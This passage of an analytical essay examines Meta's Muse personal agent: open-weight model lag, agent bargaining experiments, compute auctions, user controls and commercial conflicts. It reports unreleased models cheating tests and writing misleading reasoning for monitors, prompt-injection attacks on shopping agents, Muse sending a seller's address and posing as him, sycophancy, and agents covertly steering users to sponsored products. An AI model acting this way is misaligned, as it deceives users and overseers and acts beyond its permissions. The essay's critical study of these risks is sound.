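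In Pan and colleagues' comparison, its successor, Composer 2.5, beat the off-the-shelf Kimi K2.7 on a command-line test (76.0% to 72.7%) but lost on FrontierCode (25.6% to 30.1%) and, narrowly, on a third test. A competitor chose those tests, and Cursor trains Composer for use inside its own editor, where it may well do better.

An earlier Cursor experiment is more relevant to personal agents. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and in 2025 the company trained the model behind it using data on which suggestions people accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. An agent that offers unprompted help must also decide when not to offer it, and a supplier with millions of users can collect the same kind of data.

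This will probably work less well for personal agents, for two reasons. First, a programmer accepts or rejects an edit within seconds, but a user may not find out for months that her agent chose a bad insurance policy. Second, training on what people accept can teach a model to be agreeable instead of useful.

### Months behind

How well adaptation works depends on how good the downloadable models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag behind closed models in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

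Other measures are broadly similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The difference suggests that public tests somewhat overstate open models' abilities.

The lag also changes abruptly. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in late October, Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best downloadable models scored 32, against 58 for the leader. The release on 4 November cut that gap by more than half. A small company building agents on open models would have had a much better product in November than in October, without any work of its own.

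A three-month lag hardly matters for most errands. A model that could plan a good dinner in September can still do so in December. The lag matters more for tasks that even the best models often fail, and the list of such tasks keeps changing.

People can download these models, but the models are too large to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Someone who wants an independent agent of this quality will have to rent computers or settle for a smaller model.

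### Depending on a rival

Apple had the money to train its own models and had been doing so for years. It chose Gemini as the basis for its next models after an evaluation found Google's technology to be, in Apple's judgment, the most capable foundation. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion weights, eight times as many as Apple's own cloud model.

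Apple had more than two billion devices in use and strong reasons to want control, yet it decided that adapting a competitor's base model was the better option. This is good evidence about Apple's alternatives in early 2026, but weaker evidence about Meta's, because Apple was comparing Gemini with models that had already fallen behind.

The deal is also less risky for Apple than it would be for most companies. Google has been paying Apple around $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on its devices, so both would lose a lot if they fell out. Startups don't have that protection. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf a few days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Cognition bought Windsurf the following month, which may help explain Cognition's enthusiasm for models it can run itself.

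Open weights remove that danger, because nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. But they bring political risk. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, has told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. If American companies had to give up Chinese models, they would fall back on Ergo or something like it, and the lag would roughly double by Raschka's measure.

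Avoiding dependence on rivals is a good reason for Meta to train its own models, even if they are no better than its rivals' models. Meta competes with Google for advertising and with OpenAI for users, and either could raise its prices once Muse depended on its models. Independence benefits Meta, but users gain only if it makes Muse cheaper, more reliable or better.

### What Meta's money buys

Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it told investors to expect $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. In June 2025 it also spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Wang. Zuckerberg recalled on Cheeky Pint that he had approved a cheque of "like $100 billion, $200 billion" before seeing the models, and had asked Wang whether he was sure it would work.

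Comparing that spending with Meta's fourth place on GDPx, or with Apple's reported $1 billion a year, is unfair to Meta because most of the money goes on data centres. Meta also uses these for its advertising and recommendation systems, and would need them to run an open-weight model for billions of people. Apple's fee pays for a model, not for buildings and chips. The relevant cost is how much more Meta spends on training Muse models than it would spend on adapting someone else's, and Meta doesn't publish that figure.

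The possible savings are easier to estimate. At list prices, Ember costs $0.27 less per index task than Haiku 5.5. About 2.5 million people a day used Muse in October. If each gave it one such task a day, using Ember instead of Haiku would save about $250 million a year, which wouldn't come close to justifying Meta's investment. If a billion people a day did the same, the saving would be about $99 billion a year.

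The larger figure is surely too high, since most errands are much easier than index tasks and a customer that size would get a discount. But even a tenth of it would pay for a lot of training. Meta's case for training its own models therefore depends heavily on reaching the scale Zuckerberg predicts, and it is stronger on cost than on quality.

Owning a large model also helps a company make small ones. Meta says it will use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone who uses Muse. OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, so a company that only has access to those models can't freely use them this way. A company that downloads an open-weight model often can, depending on the licence. Meta therefore needed a strong model that it could freely use to train others, but it didn't necessarily need to train that model from scratch.

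### Training for each user

The claim that every user should have their own trained model has the least support. Adapters did far worse than retrieval in Salemi and Zamani's comparison, and a supplier would have to retrain them whenever it changed the base model. Muse, which has more funding than almost any other agent, appears to personalize with text instead of training a model for each user.

Product training also spreads what one user's agent learns to other users' agents. If one person's agent discovers how to cancel a gym membership when the gym makes it difficult, further training can pass the method on to everybody's agent. An adapter trained only on that person's data would make the method available only to that person, who has already cancelled.

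Training for each user could still be worthwhile to capture things that are hard to put into notes, such as how someone writes to their mother. An adapter also takes up no space in the context window, which would help a small model on a phone. Both benefits are plausible, but they affect how polished an agent's work is more than whether it can do the work.

### A comparison that would settle it

The obvious experiment is to change only the model and keep the agent's software, tools and user data the same. Volunteers would let the agent use their real notes, email and calendars without knowing which model was running each day. The researchers would record how many tasks the agent finished without correction, what each task cost, and how many serious mistakes the agent made.

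Four models would be enough to start with: Muse Wonder, a leading general model such as Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro as downloaded, and Kimi K3.1 Pro after further training on the agent's own tools. Comparing the two versions of Kimi would show how much difference the further training makes. Giving half the volunteers on the trained version their own adapters would test the effect of training for each user.

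Measuring the value of Meta's base model is harder. If Muse Wonder beat Claude, the reason might be its base model or Meta's post-training for this kind of work. Meta could separate the two by giving an open-weight model the same post-training and running both models in Muse. If the adapted model did just as well, training a base model from scratch would have given Meta independence and perhaps lower costs, but not a better agent.

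The models would also need equal budgets. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, at about ten times the cost. That gap is larger than the gap between Opus and Muse Wonder, so an experimenter could make almost any model win by raising its effort setting.

The software each model runs in also complicates the comparison. When each model ran in its maker's own coding agent, Muse Ember scored 46 and Haiku 37, although they tie on the general index. The choice of tests may explain much of the lead that might otherwise be credited to Meta's training of Ember for its own software, because Ember beats Haiku on Terminal-Bench and loses to it on FrontierCode both in the makers' agents and in the general index. Running every model in at least two agents, one of them built by neither developer, would help to separate the model's ability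 from its fit with a particular agent.

The experiment could be small. If one model completes 85% of tasks and another 88%, testing each on about 2,000 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Muse's users probably give it that many tasks every few minutes. Independent researchers could run most of the comparison with OpenClaw, which already lets people change the model while keeping the same notes, but they would need Meta's help to test Meta's post-training on another company's base model.

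## Would wide distribution balance power?

A gap in ability between two agents matters when they are bargaining with each other, but hardly at all when each is planning its own user's dinner. Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument is mainly about contests, such as two superintelligent lawyers facing each other in court. The argument depends on nobody's agent being much stronger than anyone else's once everyone has one. Researchers have begun to test what happens when some agents are stronger.

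### Bargaining with a weaker agent

In the most realistic experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's own belongings. Each of 69 Anthropic employees received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting them again.

The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Afterwards, people exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

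For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost buyers and sellers roughly 12 or 13%. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference, so users could not easily make up for a weak model with better instructions.

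Participants also hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint. They then saw their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That split could easily be chance, though a sample this small could also miss a moderate preference for Opus. These people could compare their results, but someone shopping with Muse never sees what a better agent would have paid. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's view that users will abandon agents that serve them badly.

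The losses were more uneven in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and property. The benchmark was DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, bargaining with a copy of itself. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker models paid 1 to 2% more as buyers and received 7 to 14% less as sellers. Ordinary shoppers might therefore lose less than sellers, but the sample included homes, and 2% of the average payment was nearly $30,000.

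Some weak agents also ignored instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases. Others told the seller their budget and paid more than the list price. Agents with large budgets bargained less hard, a flaw that would cost rich users more than poor ones.

Most of those models are now very old. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models, including more recent ones. The weakest group accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time, the middle group 0.6%, and the strongest group never. Better models seem to avoid these mistakes, but having the stronger agent is still an advantage. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2.

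Liang and Xu also found that giving everyone an equally good agent might not produce an even contest. One reason is that models bargain differently. Buyers got 38% of the total gain from the deal when both sides used GPT-5.2, but 91% when both used Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba. If one supplier's agent represented everybody, the way it bargains could favour buyers or sellers across a whole market.

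The other is patience, which mattered more than any other factor tested. In tests with OpenAI's models, buyers got about 67% of the gain when they could wait and the seller could not, and about 26% when the reverse was true. Someone who has to sell her car by Friday to pay the rent is in a weak position even if her agent is as good as the buyer's. She can tell it to act as if she had all month, but then she risks not having the money by Friday.

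### Markets full of agents

Most purchases involve choosing among many sellers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated such choices in *Magentic Marketplace*, using agents for 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. When the software gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This supports Zuckerberg's hopes, since a good agent can ask every plausible restaurant about parking and prices, which few people would bother to do.

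The agents did worse when they had to run their own searches, and worse still when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, typically by 10 to 30 times over later ones, so a business could gain more by responding faster than by lowering its price.

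Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some invented awards or reviews, and some used prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent mistakes it for instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent their users' money to the cheating businesses.

This is awkward for those who want agents to run on people's own devices, because only small models fit there. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about shoppers whose on-device agents bargain against merchants with large models in the cloud. Big companies have already started using agents to bargain. Liang and Xu note that Walmart negotiates with thousands of suppliers through agents from the firm Pactum.

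People who use agents may also face prejudice. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI earned about 18% less than players presented as human in mixed groups, even when the AI was said to be acting for a person. Human players made more of their two-player deals with each other, but there was no clear sign that they gave AI partners worse terms. The gap was larger where humans were in the majority, so it may shrink as agents become common, which modestly supports wide distribution.

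A better argument for wide distribution is that agents can increase the total gain. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people bargained in groups of three with help from a model that was better than humans at the game. The model's proposals created more value for the whole group than people's own proposals did. When the model only gave advice, people often changed or ignored the advice and lost much of the benefit. They did better when they let the model act for them.

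None of these experiments shows that a person with a weak agent does worse than a person with no agent. Many of the things sold in Project Deal might otherwise have stayed in a closet, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. Wide distribution could easily make nearly everyone better off. But a balance of power depends on how strong people are relative to each other, and the results on that are much less encouraging.

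### Who would win Meta's auction

An agent's strength also depends on how much compute its user can afford, as Claude Opus 5.5's scores at different effort settings showed. Wang told Axios that the "vast majority" of Muse users should be able to do what they need in the free tier. Users who want more currently pay a fixed monthly price.

Zuckerberg plans to replace this kind of pricing with the auction that Daly and Serious Insights criticised. Meta's essay does not give the rules, but in a common design the supplier ranks the bids, serves the highest bidders until it runs out of capacity, and charges each of them the highest losing bid. At four in the morning, when few people are bidding, the price could fall to little more than the cost of electricity, which would greatly benefit people who can wait.

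Suppose one block of compute is left this evening and two people want it. Rosa has $1,000 a month after paying for essentials. Her insurer has refused to cover a treatment, and her appeal is due tomorrow. She would give up a tenth of her spare money for the block, so she bids $100. Martin has $20,000 a month to spare and wants his agent to redesign his garden. He would give up a hundredth of his spare money, so he bids $200. Martin gets the block and pays $100, the amount Rosa bid.

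Rosa's need is ten times as great as Martin's, measured by the share of spare money each would give up. But the auction ranks bids in dollars, so she loses, which is the outcome Daly objected to.

Economists have a fairly good reply to this. They would give people equal allowances of compute and let them trade. If Rosa owned the block, she could use it for her appeal or sell it to Martin for $150. Meta's promised free version resembles such an allowance, although Zuckerberg doesn't propose letting people sell what they don't use.

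The case is harder when the other bidder is the insurer. If the treatment costs $40,000, the insurer could reasonably spend thousands to avoid paying for it. Rosa has just as much at stake, but she can't afford to match that bid. Any compute the insurer buys also makes her agent less effective, whereas losing the block to Martin's garden does her no further harm.

Suppose the merits are evenly balanced and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the compute used. If both sides have one free unit and the insurer buys nine more, Rosa's chance falls from 50% to 1/11, or about 9%. If both have ten free units, the same purchase lowers her chance to 10/29, or about 34%. A generous free allowance would help her much more than a low price, because the insurer would pay the low price too.

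This example assumes that more compute always helps. A simple appeal may have a limited number of good arguments, and Rosa would then need only enough compute to find them. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) expect that a good-enough tier could be viable for most basic uses where the benefits of extra spending taper off. Falling prices also make generous allowances more affordable. In July, *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that Muse Spark 1.1 cost a fraction of the $25 to $50 that close rivals charged per million output tokens.

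### A system that improves itself

Large differences in bargaining power would look small beside the self-improving system that Zuckerberg worries about, with 10 of every 100 units of compute and a hundredfold gain in efficiency. His remedy is to direct most compute to people's own goals. Whether that works depends on how much of the gain reaches people's agents:

| Efficiency gain in people's agents | System's effective units | People's effective units | People's share |
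|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| 50 times | 1,000 | 4,500 | 82% |
| 100 times | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

People stay ahead if their agents become at least about 11 times as efficient. Wide distribution can therefore still work if the labs share only partially, but it fails badly if they share nothing.

The balance also depends on how quickly improvements reach people's agents. Suppose the system doubles its efficiency every month. With nine times the hardware, people stay ahead as long as their agents receive each improvement within about 3.2 months. The three-month lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model would be just short enough. If efficiency doubled every two weeks, improvements would have to arrive within about six weeks.

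Labs have a strong commercial reason to delay wide distribution. Zuckerberg writes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He also expects any lab that doesn't put substantial compute into self-improvement to fall behind, so each lab will be tempted to take compute away from users. He doesn't explain what would make labs follow his plan.

Sharing also has a drawback if the gain arrives as a new model that the self-improving system designed. People's agents would then be products of the system they were supposed to check.

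The table probably also overstates the strength of people's agents. Their 90 units would be spread over billions of errands, while the system could direct all its intelligence at one aim. People would still own the power stations and data centres, but this would be a considerable advantage only while they could tell that something was wrong and agree to act.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

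Raschka compared models the public can use, but labs have stronger ones. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a version of the situation Zuckerberg considers most dangerous, in which labs keep powerful models for themselves, is already happening. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One of these, a research version of Claude, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented. More than two dozen sources described debates among employees at the two companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

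The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But the companies' replies don't contradict the main point. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

So Zuckerberg seems to be right that the best models are concentrated in a few labs. But the reason is that these models were, according to the sources, difficult if not impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Developers train them by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to cheat. Some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. That counts against Zuckerberg's solution and supports Newton's objection that spreading AI is no substitute for controlling it.

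Keeping the best model private isn't safe either, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged. A lab that uses its best model only for its own research may end up in the worst row of the table, with a self-improving system whose gains nobody else receives. Some insiders want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. That could spread new medicines and better software widely, but it would leave the labs with the power Zuckerberg worries about.

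A temporary delay that gives defenders a head start is easier to justify than an indefinite one, which is less useful because other developers will probably catch up. Even Zuckerberg would allow the US government "potentially some period of advantage" with advanced systems, so he accepts that ordinary people may sometimes have to wait.

Labs could also delay a public release and still be subject to outside checks. Davidson and colleagues want labs to share their strongest systems with certain stakeholders, who could use a model that was not yet safe to release to everyone.

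### What equal access would have to mean

Sharp and colleagues divide access to agents into availability, quality and quantity. A free version of Muse provides availability, but it does little for a person with one decent agent who faces a company with a thousand excellent ones. However, each added agent can bring much less benefit when the agents are all alike.

Under the idea of universal basic agency, everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be really useful, even if others had better ones or more of them. This would be a sensible standard for filling in forms, learning a language or claiming a benefit, because a neighbour's better agent takes nothing away from you. It is not enough in a contest, where how good your agent needs to be depends on your opponent.

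For Zuckerberg's premise to hold in contests, someone would have to limit the stronger side as well as help the weaker one. Courts already limit the length of written and oral arguments. They could also cap the compute each side uses, or make a richer party buy its opponent an equal amount. A cap would be hard to enforce because a company could do much of the work before the case began. Making the richer party pay for both sides looks more practical.

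Markets have no judge to impose such rules. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a proposal for credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but suggests that a solution may not come easily. A large retailer would have little reason to accept that restriction. Fixed prices might protect people better. If a shop charges everyone the same price, a customer with a better negotiating agent gains no advantage, and governments could stop agents from bringing haggling back to ordinary shopping.

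Users would also need to know how much they were losing. Sharp and colleagues suggest testing free and premium agents on the same tasks. A tester could publish the financial difference, so that users would know the free agent typically paid, say, 4% more for a used car.

Equal access at the frontier would mean that labs shared their improvements within months, and that independent institutions could examine and use the strongest models in the meantime. It would also require agents that actually work for their users.

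## Whose interests the agent serves, and how a user controls it

Muse's users have four main ways to control it: permissions for each app, requests for approval before sensitive actions, a separate agent called Sentinel that checks whatever goes out to the internet, and an audit trail. These controls protect mostly against mistakes and intruders, and do much less to stop an agent from favouring its supplier.

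### What each control can catch

Users control what Muse can access by setting permissions. A user can let it read her email but not send any, and Axios reports that she can limit a permission to a particular task or service. Permissions are the firmest control because ordinary software can enforce them even if the model misbehaves, for example by blocking its access to a bank account.

But a permission may give an agent access to more than the user expects. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had never connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, and the notifications contained the messages. Reuters reproduced this with staff from Signal and the AI Now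 Institute. On an Apple laptop, Muse got the messages through screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities. Meta replied that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. Even if so, someone who taps "allow" during setup may not realise that this lets Muse read her sister's messages.

Permissions also don't determine what the agent does with its access. In late September, Matt Robb, a tech reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price, sent the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup while Robb was out. Robb had turned on a standing permission for Marketplace messages but expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). The buyer waited about 20 minutes and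 left without the keyboard. Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Meta said it was investigating.

Robb says he then told Muse to stop sharing his address, but when he tested it with friends, Muse sent the address out again, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*. An instruction in the chat is only text in the context window, and the model can fail to follow it. Withdrawing the permission would have been more reliable, but then Muse couldn't have sold the keyboard.

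### Approval fatigue

Muse's requests for approval protect users only if they read them. The best evidence on whether people do comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read them. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring.

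They caught the command 13.6% of the time. Early in a session they caught about 17%, and after 50 or more requests only about 5%. An automated check, in which another model reviews each action, caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

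People stopped six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the automated check, so adding human review after the software would have made very little difference.

Anthropic was arguing for its automated mode, and the testers had none of their own code or money at stake. A shopping basket is also easier to read than a computer command. Muse's users probably do better than 13.6%, especially on large purchases, but that doesn't mean they read everything they approve.

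Asking fewer, broader questions may help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. For a dinner party, Muse could ask once whether to invite seven named people and spend up to $120 on food. The user is more likely to think about that question than about a dozen separate requests. But approving a plan gives the agent more freedom, as Robb's standing permission did.

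### Sentinel and prompt injection

Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse works in a closed-off part of its virtual machine, and that the security services run outside that part. When Muse proposes to send something to the internet, Sentinel, Meta's automated check, decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. Muse can't override that decision. It also never receives the user's real passwords, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

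Meta designed the system assuming that someone may be attacking the agent through the data it reads. The main danger is prompt injection. A model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. For example, a shop's page could include a line telling AI agents to forward the customer's recent emails, and the agent might do it.

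Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks of this sort ten times each against several coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automated check on. Without it, the average success rate was 0.09%. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% with its own automated review on and 19.03% without it. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model that was not in the test.

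Even if Muse matched the lowest unprotected rate, that of the Claude models, about 2,250 attacks would succeed each year if each of its 2.5 million daily users met one such attack a year. Attackers also adapt to defences. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

Meta's 2025 "Agents Rule of Two" addresses this problem. Meta advises that, without supervision, an agent should do at most two of three things in one session: read untrusted text, use private data, and change things or send messages in the outside world. A personal agent needs all three to do almost anything useful. Planning the dinner party, for example, means reading shops' websites, using notes about the guests and sending invitations. In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc interprets the rule as requiring human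 supervision when an agent does all three, though the rule also allows another reliable check. Because people review requests poorly, Muse's safety depends heavily on Sentinel being that check.

Meta gave no catch rate for Sentinel at launch, but it offers up to $130,000 for reporting a successful prompt injection that affects one user, which is a good way to find weaknesses.

Sentinel cannot prevent some failures, however well it works. It can detect a password in a message, but Robb's address would not have stood out, because a buyer would need it. An honest shop that charges $10 too much looks normal, though Sentinel can block a fraudulent one. Sentinel also offers no independent protection against Meta, which runs it.

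The audit trail lists Muse's past and planned actions. It can show a user that her agent emailed the wrong person, and it may be useful evidence in a dispute. But a user usually opens it after something has gone wrong. Because it lists actions, it also may not reveal that Muse never opened a cheaper shop's website.

### Faults before and after launch

404 Media was the first to report that Muse had serious security flaws in the weeks before its launch. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes internal posts about flaws that could have let an agent break out of its virtual machine. At least one could have given an ordinary user access to sensitive Meta databases. Teams began urgently fixing the problems on 27 August, 12 days before launch, and worked on them for several weeks.

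Security teams exist to find such flaws before launch, and Koebler acknowledges that a last push is not unusual. But an anonymous Meta employee told him that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to meet the launch date, and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This seems at odds with Zuckerberg's account that he delayed Muse for months to make it safe, although a company can delay a product and still hurry at the end.

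Chen (2026) adds in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* that internal tests found unauthorised data uploads and a case in which Muse opened a child's private iCloud photos. Chen names no outlet or document as the source of either claim, so both deserve less weight than Koebler's report.

More problems emerged after launch. In September, an outside researcher found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, and Meta responded by clarifying a safety warning in Muse, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), which cites The Information. By mid-November, Paul had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about things Muse did without being asked. One man who used it to check the weather and tides for fishing received the balances of two bank accounts he had never discussed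 with it. Others got messages about childcare requests or orders they hadn't made.

The employees feared that Muse was mixing up people's accounts. Meta called the cases isolated and attributed many of them to hallucination, where a model makes things up, which it said it had already addressed. Reuters couldn't establish which explanation was right. Showing a user an invented bank balance is less alarming than showing her a stranger's real one, but it could still lead her to overdraw her account.

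Two dozen complaints are not enough to estimate the failure rate of a product with millions of users. Meta's own tests could measure it. In October, Meta called Muse Wonder "our most aligned model to date" and said a full report with additional safety evaluations would follow, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026). Meta still recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action.

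### Popularity and flattery

Zuckerberg infers that if billions of people trust their agents, the industry will have solved alignment to users' interests. That follows only if users can tell which agent serves them best and prefer that agent. The participants in Project Deal failed to tell which agent served them best, and there is good evidence that people often don't prefer the one that does.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. In May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it before release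 seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

User approval was exactly the signal that misled OpenAI. Public complaints did get the update withdrawn within days, which counts in Zuckerberg's favour. But the flattery was so crude that people shared screenshots of it as jokes, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

Experiments suggest that a flattering agent would be popular. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

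Memory can worsen a model's tendency to agree with its user. Shomik Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested how five models responded with and without that history. A stored profile of the user tended to increase agreement the most, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the effect didn't depend on knowing the user, since Meta's Llama 4 Scout agreed 15% more after made-up conversations that didn't involve them.

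These models are more than a year old, and developers have worked to reduce flattery since. Still, Muse keeps the kind of profile that had the largest effect. Suppose a user asks whether to resign, and Muse's notes record that she is fed up with her manager. The notes help Muse understand the question, but they also show which answer she wants. Meta could have a second model answer without seeing the notes, and tell the user when the two answers differ.

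### When the supplier earns from the user's choices

Flattery can develop without anyone intending it, but Meta has a direct financial reason to care which purchases the agent recommends. In October 2026 it said that Muse should earn more per user than its apps do. Those apps bring in roughly $65 a year in advertising for each daily user, going by Meta's $59.36 billion quarter. If merchants paid Meta 5% of Muse's average purchase of about $200, a user would have to buy something six or seven times a year to match that. Facebook alone earned over $200 per user in the US and Canada in 2023, the last year for which Meta published the figure, and matching that would take more than 20 purchases a year.

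Subscriptions create less of a conflict, because someone who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year even if she never buys anything through Muse. Free-tier users therefore have the most reason to worry, and they are the billions of people Zuckerberg most wants to reach.

A supplier can steer purchases without telling the agent to cheat anyone. It could train the agent on completed sales, which would reward the agent for persuading people to buy. Or it could put shops that pay a fee at the top of the search results. The models in Magentic Marketplace strongly favoured the first offer, so changing the order might be enough to steer purchases.

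When OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee and said product results were unsponsored. But when several shops sold the same item, it ranked them partly by whether they used the checkout, along with price and availability. That may help customers, since a built-in checkout is convenient, but it also helps OpenAI, and customers can't tell how much the ranking reflects their convenience or OpenAI's benefit.

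Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2026) measured how well people's choices can be steered. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose a book from a large catalogue with either an ordinary search engine or a conversational AI agent. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The search engine gave sponsored books better placement, and 22.4% of its users chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When the agent tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% chose one. Labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference, and when the researchers told the agent to hide its intent, fewer than 10% detected it.

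A free book is a low-stakes choice, and people might resist persuasion more when buying a car. But they would have to notice it, and most of these participants didn't. An agent that buys without showing the user the alternatives wouldn't need to persuade them.

Models also differ in how readily they put a company's interests ahead of the user's. Addison Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions that set the two in conflict. 83% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored option that cost almost twice as much. So a general instruction to be helpful doesn't reliably protect users when the company adds a competing instruction.

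None of this shows that Muse steers anyone. Meta says Muse doesn't share conversations or the data in a user's virtual machine with Meta's advertising systems, although Chen reports that purchases made through Muse can still affect which ads a person sees. That separation protects a user's data but doesn't address how Muse chooses a shop. Outside testers could check for steering by sending Muse thousands of identical shopping requests and comparing how often it picked shops that pay a fee with how often it picked equally good shops that don't. They would need Meta to disclose the fees, which a legal duty of loyalty could require.

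### Harm to other people

The man who came to buy Robb's keyboard had never agreed to deal with Muse. He drove there with his wife and daughter, and when he messaged from outside, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" in Robb's name. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that he had no reason to think he was talking to software. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a similar concern about friends and relatives whose details end up in an agent's memory.

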